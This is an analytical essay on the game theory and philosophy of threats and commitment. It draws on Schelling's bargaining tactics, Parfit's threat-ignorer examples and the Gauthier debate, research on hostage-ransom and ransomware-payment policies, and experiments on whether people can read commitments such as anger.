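A threat has no effect on someone who never hears it. Schelling points out that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can't find at home, and that a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's friends or relatives. He suggests a law requiring the immediate confinement of everyone close to the victim, though he admits it may be impractical. Employers can rotate watchmen or assign them in random pairs, so that a criminal doesn't know whom to threaten.

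Negotiators can be unreachable on one subject while talking freely about another. Suppose two countries are bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, the first country has to make its threat on another occasion.

A target who leaves town to avoid receiving a threat must again act before the threatener commits himself, since leaving won't help once he has done so and sent the threat. He may also reach her another way, such as through a newspaper or a relative who can still be contacted.

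### Letting someone else decide

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. The seller has to accept $16,000 if he can see the contract and prefers that price to no sale.

The seller can undo this by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and saying that otherwise he will sell for $16,000. The third party would win nothing from a sale at that price, so he does better to take the money.

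A target on the island who promised to pay a friend 98 if she gave in would have the same problem. Her friend expects never to collect, so the threatener could give him 1 to tear up the promise. The target would then be free to comply, and if she did, the threatener would still be 3 ahead. She would do better with a penalty that destroyed something of hers, because nobody could be paid to release her from it. Schelling's own remedy is to make bets with many people, so that negotiating with them all costs too much.

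An agent can provide the same protection without a bet. If a company's directors authorise him to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, he has no power to offer more. This works only if the seller sees the instructions, and he can still defeat them by waiting or by reaching the directors. An agent may also have his own reasons to hold out, as an insurance company does when a concession to one claimant would encourage others. But Schelling notes that some agents are rewarded mainly for reaching an agreement, however bad its terms, and they would be a poor choice for someone who wants to refuse.

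### Making payment a crime

Schelling mentions that England once treated buying off coastal pirates as a serious crime. A village that pays pirates to leave gets the whole benefit of the payment, but the payment encourages piracy, and much of the resulting harm falls on other villages. This is a reason to punish such payments, even though it seems cruel to punish people for buying their own safety.

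Suppose a village loses 4 if it pays raiders and 20 if it refuses, but each payment attracts raids in which its neighbours lose 30 between them. The village will pay, even though the total loss is 34 if it pays and only 20 if it refuses. The target on the island bore all the losses from giving in, so she had reason enough to bind herself, but the villages need somebody to bind them all. A fine of more than 16 for paying, for example, would make refusal the better choice for the village.

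A law against paying ransom has the advantage that pirates can find out about it in advance and a frightened villager cannot repeal it. For the same reason, Schelling thinks an American president's negotiators are in a stronger position if Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not meet in time to change them. But such a ban protects nobody if the authorities will not enforce it, and they may be reluctant to prosecute a parent who has ransomed a child. People can also pay in secret.

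### Staking a reputation

A target who expects many demands can announce that she never gives in to threats. If giving in to one threatener would invite the others, he can see that she has a reason to refuse him. Schelling calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but he notes that it requires publicity. Other people must know what she said and what she did, so a threatener can weaken her position by offering to keep the deal secret.

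The threatener can also help the person who pledged to refuse explain a concession away, which Schelling calls casuistry. A union that has sworn to get a certain wage can accept less pay plus fringe benefits that nobody can convert into money, and then deny that it gave in. Governments have many ways to do this in hostage cases. The title of RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) draws a distinction that lets the United States exchange prisoners and still keep its pledge not to pay ransom. Kidnappers who wanted prisoners released have no reason to care about the distinction.

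How much reputation is worth when the same parties meet again and again depends on assumptions that formal models of repeated dealings make explicit.

### Schelling's Case

The most drastic way to bind oneself to refuse is to become someone threats cannot influence. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate values that make them harder to discipline with threats, and he lists drugging one's brain among the ways to evade extortion. Parfit built a story on this idea and later named the story "Schelling's Case".

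A robber breaks into a man's house, orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to kill his children one by one if he refuses. The police are on their way but cannot arrive for fifteen minutes. Giving in is also dangerous, because the family could identify the robber's car and he might kill them all to avoid being caught.

A man whom a robber is trying to force to open a safe has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. Soon he says that he loves his children and would like the robber to kill them. Torture doesn't help either, because he says it is agony and asks for more. The robber can do nothing to make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to fear that the man will note down his car's number, and his best course is to leave before the police arrive.

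The drug therefore reduces the danger by making the threat useless for getting the gold and making the man a less dangerous witness. He might still hurt his children himself, but he has no gun, and Parfit thinks this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

Unlike someone who announces a policy in advance, the man takes the drug after the robber has threatened him. This can still work because the robber has not committed himself to carrying out the threat. He would kill a child only to get the gold, so he has no reason to kill one once the gold is out of reach. If he were a threat-fulfiller, he would carry out the threat anyway, and taking the drug would have been a disastrous mistake.

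David Gauthier suggested that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit replied by adding to the example that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The robber then needs no further proof, so the man does harm for no benefit when he burns his manuscripts or beats his children. Whether such acts could still be rational is a separate question. The robber has to know about the drug, because if he had missed it and thought the man was acting, he might have shot a child to find out.

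Nothing the robber says can reverse the drug, and it needs to last only until the police come. It would be a bad way to deal with repeated threats, because a man who has taken it cannot respond sensibly to anything, including warnings. The slave on the island needed a lasting disposition that would make her ignore threats without impairing the rest of her judgement.

### When a hostage is worth too much

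Governments have mostly relied on law and reputation. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. In their model, the government also decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that a hostage-taking attempt fails.

In *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), the government first chooses its spending. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking hostages and of winning a concession, and attack if they expect to gain. The game has four possible endings, shown here with invented payoffs.

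| Ending | Terrorists | Government |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| The attempt to take hostages fails | −5 | 0 |
| They take hostages and the government concedes | +10 | −40 |
| They take hostages and the government refuses | −2 | between 0 and −100 |

The government does not know beforehand what refusing will cost, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. Suppose every cost between 0 and 100 is equally likely. Once the government knows who the hostage is, it will concede if refusing would cost more than 40. The terrorists therefore have a 60 per cent chance of a concession if they get that far. If half of all attempts fail, their expected payoff is

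0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2) = 0.1.

The terrorists' expected gain from attacking is just above zero, so they attack. Even if the government sincerely pledged never to concede, the terrorists can work out that it will break the pledge for a valuable enough hostage. Such a pledge fails Selten's test, and economists call it time-inconsistent.

A penalty for conceding would help. If breaking the pledge added 20 to the government's loss from conceding, it would concede only when refusing would mean a loss of more than 60. The chance of a concession would fall to 40 per cent and the terrorists' expected payoff to −1.1, so they would not attack. The penalty only has to make concessions rare enough that the terrorists expect to lose by attacking, even if the government would still concede for some hostages. More security can have the same effect. If 60 per cent of attempts failed and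 there were no penalty, the terrorists' expected payoff would be −0.92.

Sandler and Arce suggest that a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment might keep a government to a policy of not negotiating. They also give examples of governments without such a restraint. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen, in the "Irangate" affair of 1985–86. In May 1974 Israel, which had the same policy, was prepared to release prisoners to save schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot.

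Even a pledge that everyone believes can fail to deter terrorists if they want something besides the concession. Suppose publicity or martyrdom makes a refusal worth +6 to them instead of −2, and a failed attempt is worth −5. If half of their attempts fail and the government never concedes, their expected payoff is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 6 = 0.5, and they still attack. Their demand is then closer to a warning than to a threat, because they do not mind doing what they said they would do if refused.

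### Do fewer kidnappings follow?

In 1973 terrorists in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, were holding diplomats and demanding the release of prisoners. At a press conference, President Nixon said of giving in to blackmail demands that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". According to RAND, the terrorists heard his remarks on the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Nixon's answer then became general American policy.

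Schelling's rule about timing explains why Nixon's statement could not have prevented that kidnapping. The terrorists already had their hostages when they heard it. It could help only by discouraging others, but when RAND studied political kidnappings in the 1970s, it found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether more kidnappings followed. Kidnappers whose demands were refused still gained publicity, spread alarm and threw governments into crisis.

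RAND returned to the subject in 2018 with *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, which reviews 45 years of kidnappings. It concludes that earlier research offers little evidence of deterrence and that newer research also casts doubt on a deterrent effect. According to one study it mentions, however, American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

Todd Sandler has found more support for refusing. In 2016 he, Brandt and George studied kidnappings between 2001 and 2013 and found that kidnappers were more likely to take citizens of eight countries known to make concessions, most of them European, than citizens of countries that generally refused. Those years are a better test than earlier ones because the United States and Britain kept more closely to their pledges to refuse after the attacks of September 2001. In 2009 Brandt and Sandler had used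 a statistical model for counts of events to track kidnappings, aircraft hijackings and other hostage-takings over time. They found that past concessions had the strongest impact on future kidnappings.

These results do not show how many kidnappings a policy of refusal prevents, because a group that no longer expects to profit from Americans may kidnap Italians instead. The comparison between countries would then show a large benefit for the United States even if the total number of kidnappings stayed the same. Criminals and terrorists do switch in this way. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists immediately turned from hijacking to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973.

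Countries also differ in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places and in how easily kidnappers can reach those citizens. A kidnapper who seizes whichever foreigner comes along may respond to the average chance of a ransom, but not to the policy of the victim's own government.

Kidnappers' motives probably explain some of the disagreement. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, says that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and ask for money only as a "Plan B". Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after their capture. When it did demand money for the American journalist James Foley, it reportedly asked for 100 million euros, which it probably did not expect to get. A pledge to refuse ransom does little to deter a group like that, though it should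 do more to deter kidnappers who are after money, provided they believe it.

### The people already held, and the payments nobody admits

Even if refusing protects future travellers, it can be fatal for the current hostage. She does not benefit from the deterrence, and unlike the slave on the island, she did not choose the policy. Sandler urged governments to stop making concessions, but acknowledged that a policy of refusal leaves hostages' families in a terrible position.

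Families who disagree with the policy may negotiate in secret because they fear the government would interfere. But a government that doesn't know about a deal can wreck it by accident. In December 2014 American forces tried to rescue Luke Somers, an American hostage in Yemen whom al-Qaeda had threatened to kill within days. Somers and a South African hostage, Pierre Korkie, both died. The captors had been about to free Korkie under a deal negotiated through a charity. According to Finkelstein, the State Department supposedly did not know that they had agreed to release him.

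Governments conceal payments as well. PopMatters quotes Joel Simon, who wrote a book on hostage policy, saying that many countries in continental Europe negotiate and pay but never publicly admit it. Their voters expect them to bring people home. Simon adds that even the American government supports a family's negotiations if the kidnappers are ordinary criminals, including Mexican drug cartels. Companies often pay quietly too, to avoid lawsuits and questions about their security.

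A government that secretly pays a ransom preserves its reputation with voters, but the kidnappers it paid know that its pledge to refuse is false, and they can tell others. Secret payments also distort research on refusal. If paying encourages kidnapping, researchers who count secret payers among the countries that refuse will underestimate how much refusal helps.

### Banning ransomware payments

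Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. By the time they make the demand, they have already done most of the harm, and leaving the files locked takes no effort. One victim's refusal is therefore unlikely to get the files back. A reputation for refusing could still discourage the break-in, which takes effort and is profitable only if enough victims pay.

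Britain already barred government departments from paying ransoms. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware* describes a government proposal, put out for consultation in January 2025, to extend the ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. The ban would cover the National Health Service, local councils and schools. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported it, and in July the government said it would go ahead. The government expects the ban to make public services a less attractive target.

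Other businesses could still pay, but they would have to tell the government first, so that it could advise them and warn them if the payment might be illegal. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the government also plans to require reports of certain ransomware incidents. The measures were still proposals in February 2026, when another law firm, Goodwin, reviewed them in *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy*.

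Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the government's assumption that a ban would deter attacks untested, and warns that the effects of an attack on critical infrastructure could last longer if the operator is not allowed to pay. The government had not yet decided on the penalties. If criminals demanded £1 million from a hospital that would lose £20 million by refusing, a fine would have to exceed £19 million to make refusal cheaper, and the state would probably have to cover the hospital's losses, including the fine. The threat of dismissal or prison might make managers refuse, but it would also give them a strong reason to hide a payment.

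The effect on attackers depends on how they choose their victims. Suppose a gang gets a tenth of its ransom income from bodies covered by the ban, and all of them stop paying. If the gang attacks anyone with weak security, it would probably carry on despite the lost income, and the covered bodies would still be attacked but could no longer pay to end the attack. A gang that selects victims who are likely to pay would attack others instead. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* suggests that private firms outside the ban may become more of a target, even as the government presses them not to pay.

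Suppliers may offer a way around the ban. Goodwin notes that attackers often get into larger organisations through smaller suppliers. If a gang shut down a company that ran a hospital's computers, the hospital would suffer much of the damage, and the company might still be free to pay. Extending the ban to suppliers would close that gap, but it would deter only gangs that knew about the ban and knew which companies worked for the public sector.

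## How much others must be able to see

A threatener can inspect a time lock or look up a law, but he can't directly observe another person's disposition. Parfit's islanders are transparent, so the threatener in his example can always see when the target's disposition has changed. Real people are at best translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but sometimes get them wrong.

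### Recognising one threat-ignorer

In the repeated island game, a free life is worth 100 to the target, a life of slavery 60, and death 0. Suppose she becomes a threat-ignorer and the threatener recognises this with probability p. If he does, he leaves her alone for good. Otherwise he threatens her, she refuses, and he blows them both up. Becoming a threat-ignorer is therefore worth 100p, which is more than 60 only if p is above 0.6. If he were going to make only one demand, complying would be worth 96, so p would have to be above 0.96.

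Even this is too favourable to the threat-ignorer, because it assumes that the threatener always enslaves an ordinary person. If he reads people imperfectly, he will sometimes mistake an ordinary person for a threat-ignorer and leave her alone. If he makes that mistake with probability f, staying ordinary is worth 100f + 60(1 − f), or 60 + 40f. The target then gains by becoming a threat-ignorer only if 100p is greater than 60 + 40f.

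| Chance he sees a threat-ignorer as one (p) | Chance he sees an ordinary person as one (f) | Value of being a threat-ignorer | Value of staying ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 68 |
| 70% | 30% | 70 | 72 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 80 |

If he is equally likely to make either mistake, he has to be right more than five times in seven, or about 71 per cent. In the bottom row, her disposition is completely hidden and he is only guessing. A disposition to refuse cannot help her then, because he is just as likely to leave her alone without it, and when he doesn't, she dies because of it.

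The table also shows why Parfit thinks it would be best to appear to be a threat-ignorer while remaining self-interested. Someone who only pretends to ignore threats gets 100 if the threatener believes her and 60 if he doesn't, whereas a real threat-ignorer gets 100 or 0 in the same two cases. Gauthier's answer, which he gave about promises, was that we are too translucent to keep up such a deception. For threats, this would mean that f is low even for people trying to raise it.

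### Why cheap displays prove little

Parfit points out that ignoring a threat when she has little to lose would not be enough to prove that someone ignores threats. A reputation for ignoring threats is useful, so people without the disposition also have reason to accept a small loss to seem to have it. Others know this, so they will still doubt that she would ignore a threat when she could lose a great deal.

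On the island, a convincing display would require a large sacrifice. An ordinary target gains 40 if the threatener mistakes her for a threat-ignorer, because she lives free instead of as a slave. She would therefore stage any effective display that required her to give up less than 40. A display that only a real threat-ignorer would make must require her to give up at least 40, but that leaves her with no more than the 60 she would have had as a slave. A person who already had the disposition would still make the display, since the threatener would otherwise kill her. But a person deciding whether to acquire the disposition would gain nothing from it.

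A threat-ignorer would do better with a test that is easy for honest people and impossible for impostors to pass. Parfit says that a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors, and the same is true of a threat-ignorer. The threatener should welcome them too, since they would stop him from threatening people who would ignore him. Ordinary people who had escaped slavery because he mistook them for threat-ignorers would be worse off.

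### When the threatener knows only the odds

Suppose the threatener cannot read individuals but knows that a share x of possible targets are threat-ignorers. He gains 40 over time from an ordinary target's work and loses 100 from an explosion. His expected gain from a threat is therefore 40(1 − x) − 100x = 40 − 140x, which is negative once x is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If he could make only one demand, worth 4, the limit would be 4/104, or just under 4 per cent. He will tolerate a much larger share of threat-ignorers when he expects the people who give in to work for him indefinitely.

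When the share of threat-ignorers is above the limit, the threatener threatens nobody, so ordinary people are as safe as threat-ignorers. He threatens everybody when the share is below the limit, and only the threat-ignorers die. A target therefore has no selfish reason to become a threat-ignorer unless doing so pushes the share over the limit. If a few threateners make threats by mistake even above the limit, threat-ignorers do worse than the people they protect. Some of them would then have reason to stop ignoring threats, until the share fell back to the limit.

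Threateners usually know something about the individual and about how common threat-ignorers are. Suppose a threatener reads people correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 30 out of 1,000 possible targets are threat-ignorers. He will recognise 27 of the 30, but he will also mistake 97 of the other 970 for threat-ignorers. Of the 124 people who look like threat-ignorers to him, only 22 per cent are. This is below 2/7 (about 29 per cent), so he does best to threaten all 124.

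A rare threat-ignorer can therefore be in danger even if she is easy to recognise, because the threatener has good reason to doubt that she is one. With 90 per cent accuracy, he should act on appearances once threat-ignorers make up a little over 4 per cent of the population. The threshold of 0.6 for a single target was based on the assumption that he would always act on appearances.

### Bagwell's result

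*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) argues that even slight errors of observation can remove the whole benefit of committing first. The result applies to the island if becoming a threat-ignorer costs the target 1, perhaps as a hypnotist's fee. The table lists her payoff first and the threatener's second.

| | He threatens her | He leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a threat-ignorer | −1, −100 | 99, 0 |
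| She stays as she is | 60, 40 | 100, 0 |

If he can see perfectly what she has done, she pays the hypnotist's fee, he leaves her alone, and she gets 99 instead of 60. Suppose instead that he misreads her 1 per cent of the time, and consider only pure strategies, in which neither of them chooses at random. If he is certain that she went to the hypnotist, he will leave her alone even if she looks as though she didn't, because he will assume that he has misread her. But then she could save the fee by not going, so her going cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

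If he is certain that she did not go to the hypnotist, he will dismiss any sign of a change as an error and threaten her anyway. Going would then kill her, so she stays away and becomes his slave. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and they would reach the same one if he could see nothing.

This argument requires a fee, but any fee is enough, however small. Without one, she would lose nothing by making the change when he was going to leave her alone anyway, so an equilibrium in which she is free would survive.

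Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If observation errors are rare, the outcome of this equilibrium is close to the one with perfect observation.

If the threatener on the island misreads the target 1 per cent of the time, she becomes a threat-ignorer with a probability of about 97.5 per cent. He leaves her alone if she looks like a threat-ignorer, and threatens her about 2.6 per cent of the time if she looks ordinary. When she looks ordinary, he is indifferent between threatening her and leaving her alone, because there is a 2/7 chance that she is a threat-ignorer he has misread. She is indifferent between becoming a threat-ignorer and staying ordinary,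 because the fee for changing is balanced by the greater danger of slavery if she doesn't pay it. The game is worth just under 99 to her, so she keeps almost the whole benefit of her commitment. Nobody has to choose at random, since the same proportions could describe a population in which nearly everyone has become a threat-ignorer.

This equilibrium exists on the island as long as he misreads her less than about 28 per cent of the time. But a mixed equilibrium close to slavery also exists, so the players could end up in either. Van Damme and Hurkens support the favourable one with a theory of how rational players choose between equilibria, which combines ideas from John Harsanyi and Selten.

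The value of commitment also depends on whether observing it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first player's move makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the move were hidden. On the island, a threatener who was certain that the target had changed would not pay to check, so the target could skip the hypnotist and save the fee. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that contests in which the second player can pay for a more or less precise signal have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

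### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's result on students in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as the island table, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. The first player could commit to a move that would earn him 4.80 marks if the second player responded as he hoped. In Bagwell's equilibrium, he would not commit and would earn 3.20.

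In the versions with errors, the first player stuck his decision to the inside of an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote his true move or the other move on the outside. The second player had to respond before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles throughout, but nobody met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many first players committed themselves.

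| Chance of a false signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

By the last round of every version, most first players were committing themselves, which contradicts Bagwell's prediction. Second players usually believed what was written on the envelope. In the versions with errors, they saw a signal of commitment 212 times and responded as Bagwell's equilibrium requires only 16 times. First players learned that the signal worked and used it more. Huck and Müller think play may have settled into the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, but too few second players saw a signal of no commitment to test this properly.

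The results are less encouraging for someone who has only one chance. When 10 per cent of signals were false, most first players did not commit themselves in the first round, but learned to do so by playing again. A first player whose signal failed could still earn 1.60 and go on to the next round, whereas the target on the island would be dead.

### Binmore's objection

The British game theorist Ken Binmore accuses Gauthier of what he calls the "transparent disposition fallacy". Gauthier argued that it pays to be trustworthy because other people can tell. Binmore thinks this relies on two doubtful assumptions: that rational people can bind themselves in advance to act in a certain way, and that others can tell when they have done so. *Social Contract II* (Binmore 1988), an earlier paper on Gauthier, aims to build a theory of the social contract for people constrained only by rational self-interest.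 If such a person announced that she would ignore all threats, others would expect her to give in as soon as refusing would leave her worse off than giving in.

The first part of the objection weakens Gauthier's argument more than Parfit's. Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to act on a useful disposition, while Parfit says only that it can be rational to acquire one. Parfit also does not assume that the target can change by an effort of will, so he allows her a hypnotist. She might not need one if she already had the right temperament.

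The best reply to the second part is that transparency is a matter of degree. People will never be fully transparent unless they are programs whose code others can read. But the target on the island doesn't need to be fully transparent. If the threatener acts on what he sees, it is enough for him to read her correctly a little over 71 per cent of the time. Experiments can test whether people are able to read each other that well.

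### How well people read anger

The economist Robert Frank suggested that anger works as a commitment. An angry person will accept a loss to hurt someone who has treated him badly, so others may hesitate to treat him badly. His anger can deter them only if they can tell beforehand that he is likely to get angry. *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people can predict this.

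Researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands photographed and filmed 131 people before telling them what game they would play. Each was then paired with a proposer, who could split €9 by keeping €4 and offering €5, or by keeping €7 and offering €2. If the person rejected the offer, neither got anything. Nobody rejected €5, but 20 of the 69 people offered €2 turned it down. Those 20 resemble threat-ignorers because they gave up money to refuse a bad deal, which would benefit them only if proposers could foresee it.

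Observers in Amsterdam then looked at pairs of these responders, one who had accepted €2 and one who had rejected it, and earned money for picking out the rejecter. Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8 per cent of the time, significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those who saw silent videos were right 51.7 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), likewise reports that observers did 10 per cent better than random guessing, or about 55 per cent accuracy.

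Observers did better with the seven rejecters whom the researchers rated as most prone to anger, picking them out from photographs 61.8 per cent of the time. This finding is less secure than the overall result because the researchers had usable recordings of only 25 responders' reactions to the low offer, and estimated the anger of the rest from the asymmetry of their faces.

If the threatener on the island could read people only as well as the observers read photographs, becoming a threat-ignorer would be a bad mistake. He would recognise a threat-ignorer 55 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary person for one 45 per cent of the time, so being a threat-ignorer would be worth 55 and staying ordinary 78. Even at 62 per cent accuracy, staying ordinary would be worth more, at 75 against 62. His task would also be harder than the observers', because they knew that exactly one of the two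 people they were shown had refused. But they were judging strangers from a few seconds of pictures, and he might have known his target for years.

A person who turns down €2 in anger might still give in to a bomb threat. We learn from the experiment whether strangers can recognise a tendency to refuse small sums, but much less about whether they could recognise someone who would refuse even if it meant dying.

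Other experiments suggest that looking angry can get a responder a better offer even if they aren't angry. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers saw a film clip of a responder and a written demand. When the demand was for 70 per cent of the money, they offered more if the responder's face was angry than if it was neutral. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the responders were actors who never had to decide whether to reject an offer. They also describe a study by Jaschke and colleagues in which proposers offered more to people with trustworthy faces, even though a trustworthy face did not predict the smallest offer a person would accept.

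If an angry face can win better offers, people who would never refuse have a reason to imitate those who would, and the face becomes weaker evidence as more of them succeed. Some signs, such as facial asymmetry, may be harder to fake. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that observers would have identified the rejecter 69 per cent of the time if they had always picked the more asymmetrical face. This is slightly below the accuracy that the target on the island needs, and the figure comes from only 20 rejecters.

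## Is it rational to refuse once the threat is made?

A threatener who correctly judges how the target will respond can still forget it later. Parfit ended the story of the enslaved islander this way in 1984, and he and Gauthier argued for years about whether her last act was rational.

### The fatal coconut

The target has become a threat-ignorer and is free. She has also made herself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. One day the threatener briefly forgets that she has changed. He wants a coconut she has just picked, so he repeats his old threat to blow them both up unless she hands it over. She knows he will do it, but she refuses, and they both die. Parfit first called this ending "How I End My Slavery", then renamed it "Your Fatal Threat" when he retold it in 2001.

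If we use the numbers from the repeated island game and say that the coconut is worth 4 to her, she got 0 by refusing, when she could have handed it over and kept a life worth 96. Even if giving in had led him to enslave her again, her life would have been worth nearly 60.

Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for her and better for no one. He doesn't conclude that she was an irrational person, since she acted on a belief she had good reason to acquire. He calls her "rationally irrational".

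The story is meant as a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. People had relied on this principle to defend keeping promises. They argued that if others can tell who is trustworthy, a person benefits from coming to believe in keeping promises even at a loss, so keeping them at a loss must be rational. Parfit applied the same reasoning to threats, where the conclusion is much harder to accept.

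### Gauthier's three versions

Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would pay. The usual self-interest theory judges each act by whether the agent can expect it to be best for her. Gauthier applied that test to dispositions instead. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is advantageous to have. He still had to say when the disposition must be advantageous, and Parfit distinguishes three answers. It is rational to act on a disposition if:

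- (A) the agent acquired it because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better;
- (B) she has reason to believe that acquiring it did make her life go better;
- (C) she has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now.

Under (A), the target is right to refuse the coconut, because she had good reason to become a threat-ignorer and was merely unlucky. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved" in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He later moved to (B), so that nobody has to act on a disposition that she knows has failed to improve her life. The target learns from the fatal threat that her disposition has failed, so under (B) she may hand over the coconut.

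Parfit answered with a case in which the disposition had already benefited her. Suppose that becoming a threat-ignorer saved her life some time ago, perhaps because she would otherwise have obeyed an order that would have killed her. Acquiring the disposition then made her life go better, even though acting on it now will kill her, so (B) implies that she should refuse. Parfit sees no reason why she should die for a coconut merely because her disposition once saved her life.

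(B) looks odder still when applied to the island numbers, even without the fatal order. If the fatal threat comes after eight periods of freedom, her life since the change has been worth 57, less than the 60 she would have had as a slave. After nine periods, it has been worth 61. (B) therefore implies that she should give up the coconut after eight periods but die for it after nine, although she has just as much to lose by dying in either case.

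Parfit also tests (B) on his version of the story in which rescuers have landed on the beach, so the target will be free if she survives. Gauthier has to agree that she should try to lose her disposition, because people who drop dispositions that become disastrous do better than people who keep them. But Parfit argues that if it would be irrational for her to keep the disposition, it can hardly be rational for her to act on it.

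She might be unable to lose her disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier could then say that refusing is rational because she can't do anything else. Parfit replies that if she did manage to overcome her disposition and hand over the coconut, Gauthier would have to call that rational. Her inability may excuse her from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make refusing rational.

If Gauthier accepted (C), he could avoid all these verdicts about the coconut. The disposition is about to kill her, so she has no reason to think it is making her life go better. But he would lose his argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating, because otherwise nobody would deal with her. Once the others have done their part, though, she may be able to break her promise quickly and in secret. She would then be better off without the disposition, so on (C) it would be rational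 to break the promise.

(C) also doesn't help with the drugged man in Schelling's Case, who beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing if the robber already knows about the drug, but they count as rational on all three versions because they come from a disposition that is protecting the man at that moment. Parfit remarked that even David Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims. Gauthier answered that "rationality" was a technical term in their debate, whatever we might intuitively say about the drugged man. Parfit replied that he had been asking what is rational in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it were only a definition.

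| Act | (A) Good reason to acquire the disposition | (B) It has made life better | (C) It is making life better now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the coconut soon after becoming a threat-ignorer | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| Refusing it after the disposition has saved her life | Rational | Rational | Irrational |
| Burning manuscripts under the drug | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Keeping a promise that she could safely break | Rational | Rational | Irrational |

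### Can a good policy require a bad act?

Gauthier developed some of his arguments while writing about nuclear deterrence. A government may be able to prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would be pointless. The target's refusal on the island is similar, since it protects her only if the threatener expects it before making his threat.

Gauthier argued that someone should carry out a deterrent threat even after it has failed, because the expected value of her policy had depended on her willingness to "stick to her guns". Parfit answers, "So what?" The policy was valuable because of what it might have prevented, and now that it has failed, she can't recover any of that value by keeping to it.

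Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He accepts that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, but says that retaliating would still be wrong. He sees no inconsistency, because forming the intention and carrying it out are two different actions, and he judges each on its merits. He does find it sad that rightly forming the intention might cause someone to retaliate.

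Parfit adds that the target's disposition to refuse deters the threatener without her actually having to refuse. If he threatens her anyway, her refusal is only an unwelcome side effect of that disposition. Parfit can therefore agree that she should arrange things so that she will refuse, and still call the refusal irrational.

Lewis limits the problem to cases where carrying out the intention would serve no purpose at the time. If someone has staked her reputation on refusing and other threateners are watching, she may have an ordinary reason to refuse. The islander has no such reason, because she will be dead and nobody else is there to see her refuse.

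Gauthier also argued for his theory from the self-interest theory. We would do better if we believed Gauthier's theory, so the self-interest theory implies that we should make ourselves believe it. Gauthier concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that this argument gives Gauthier's theory no support, whether or not the self-interest theory is true. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

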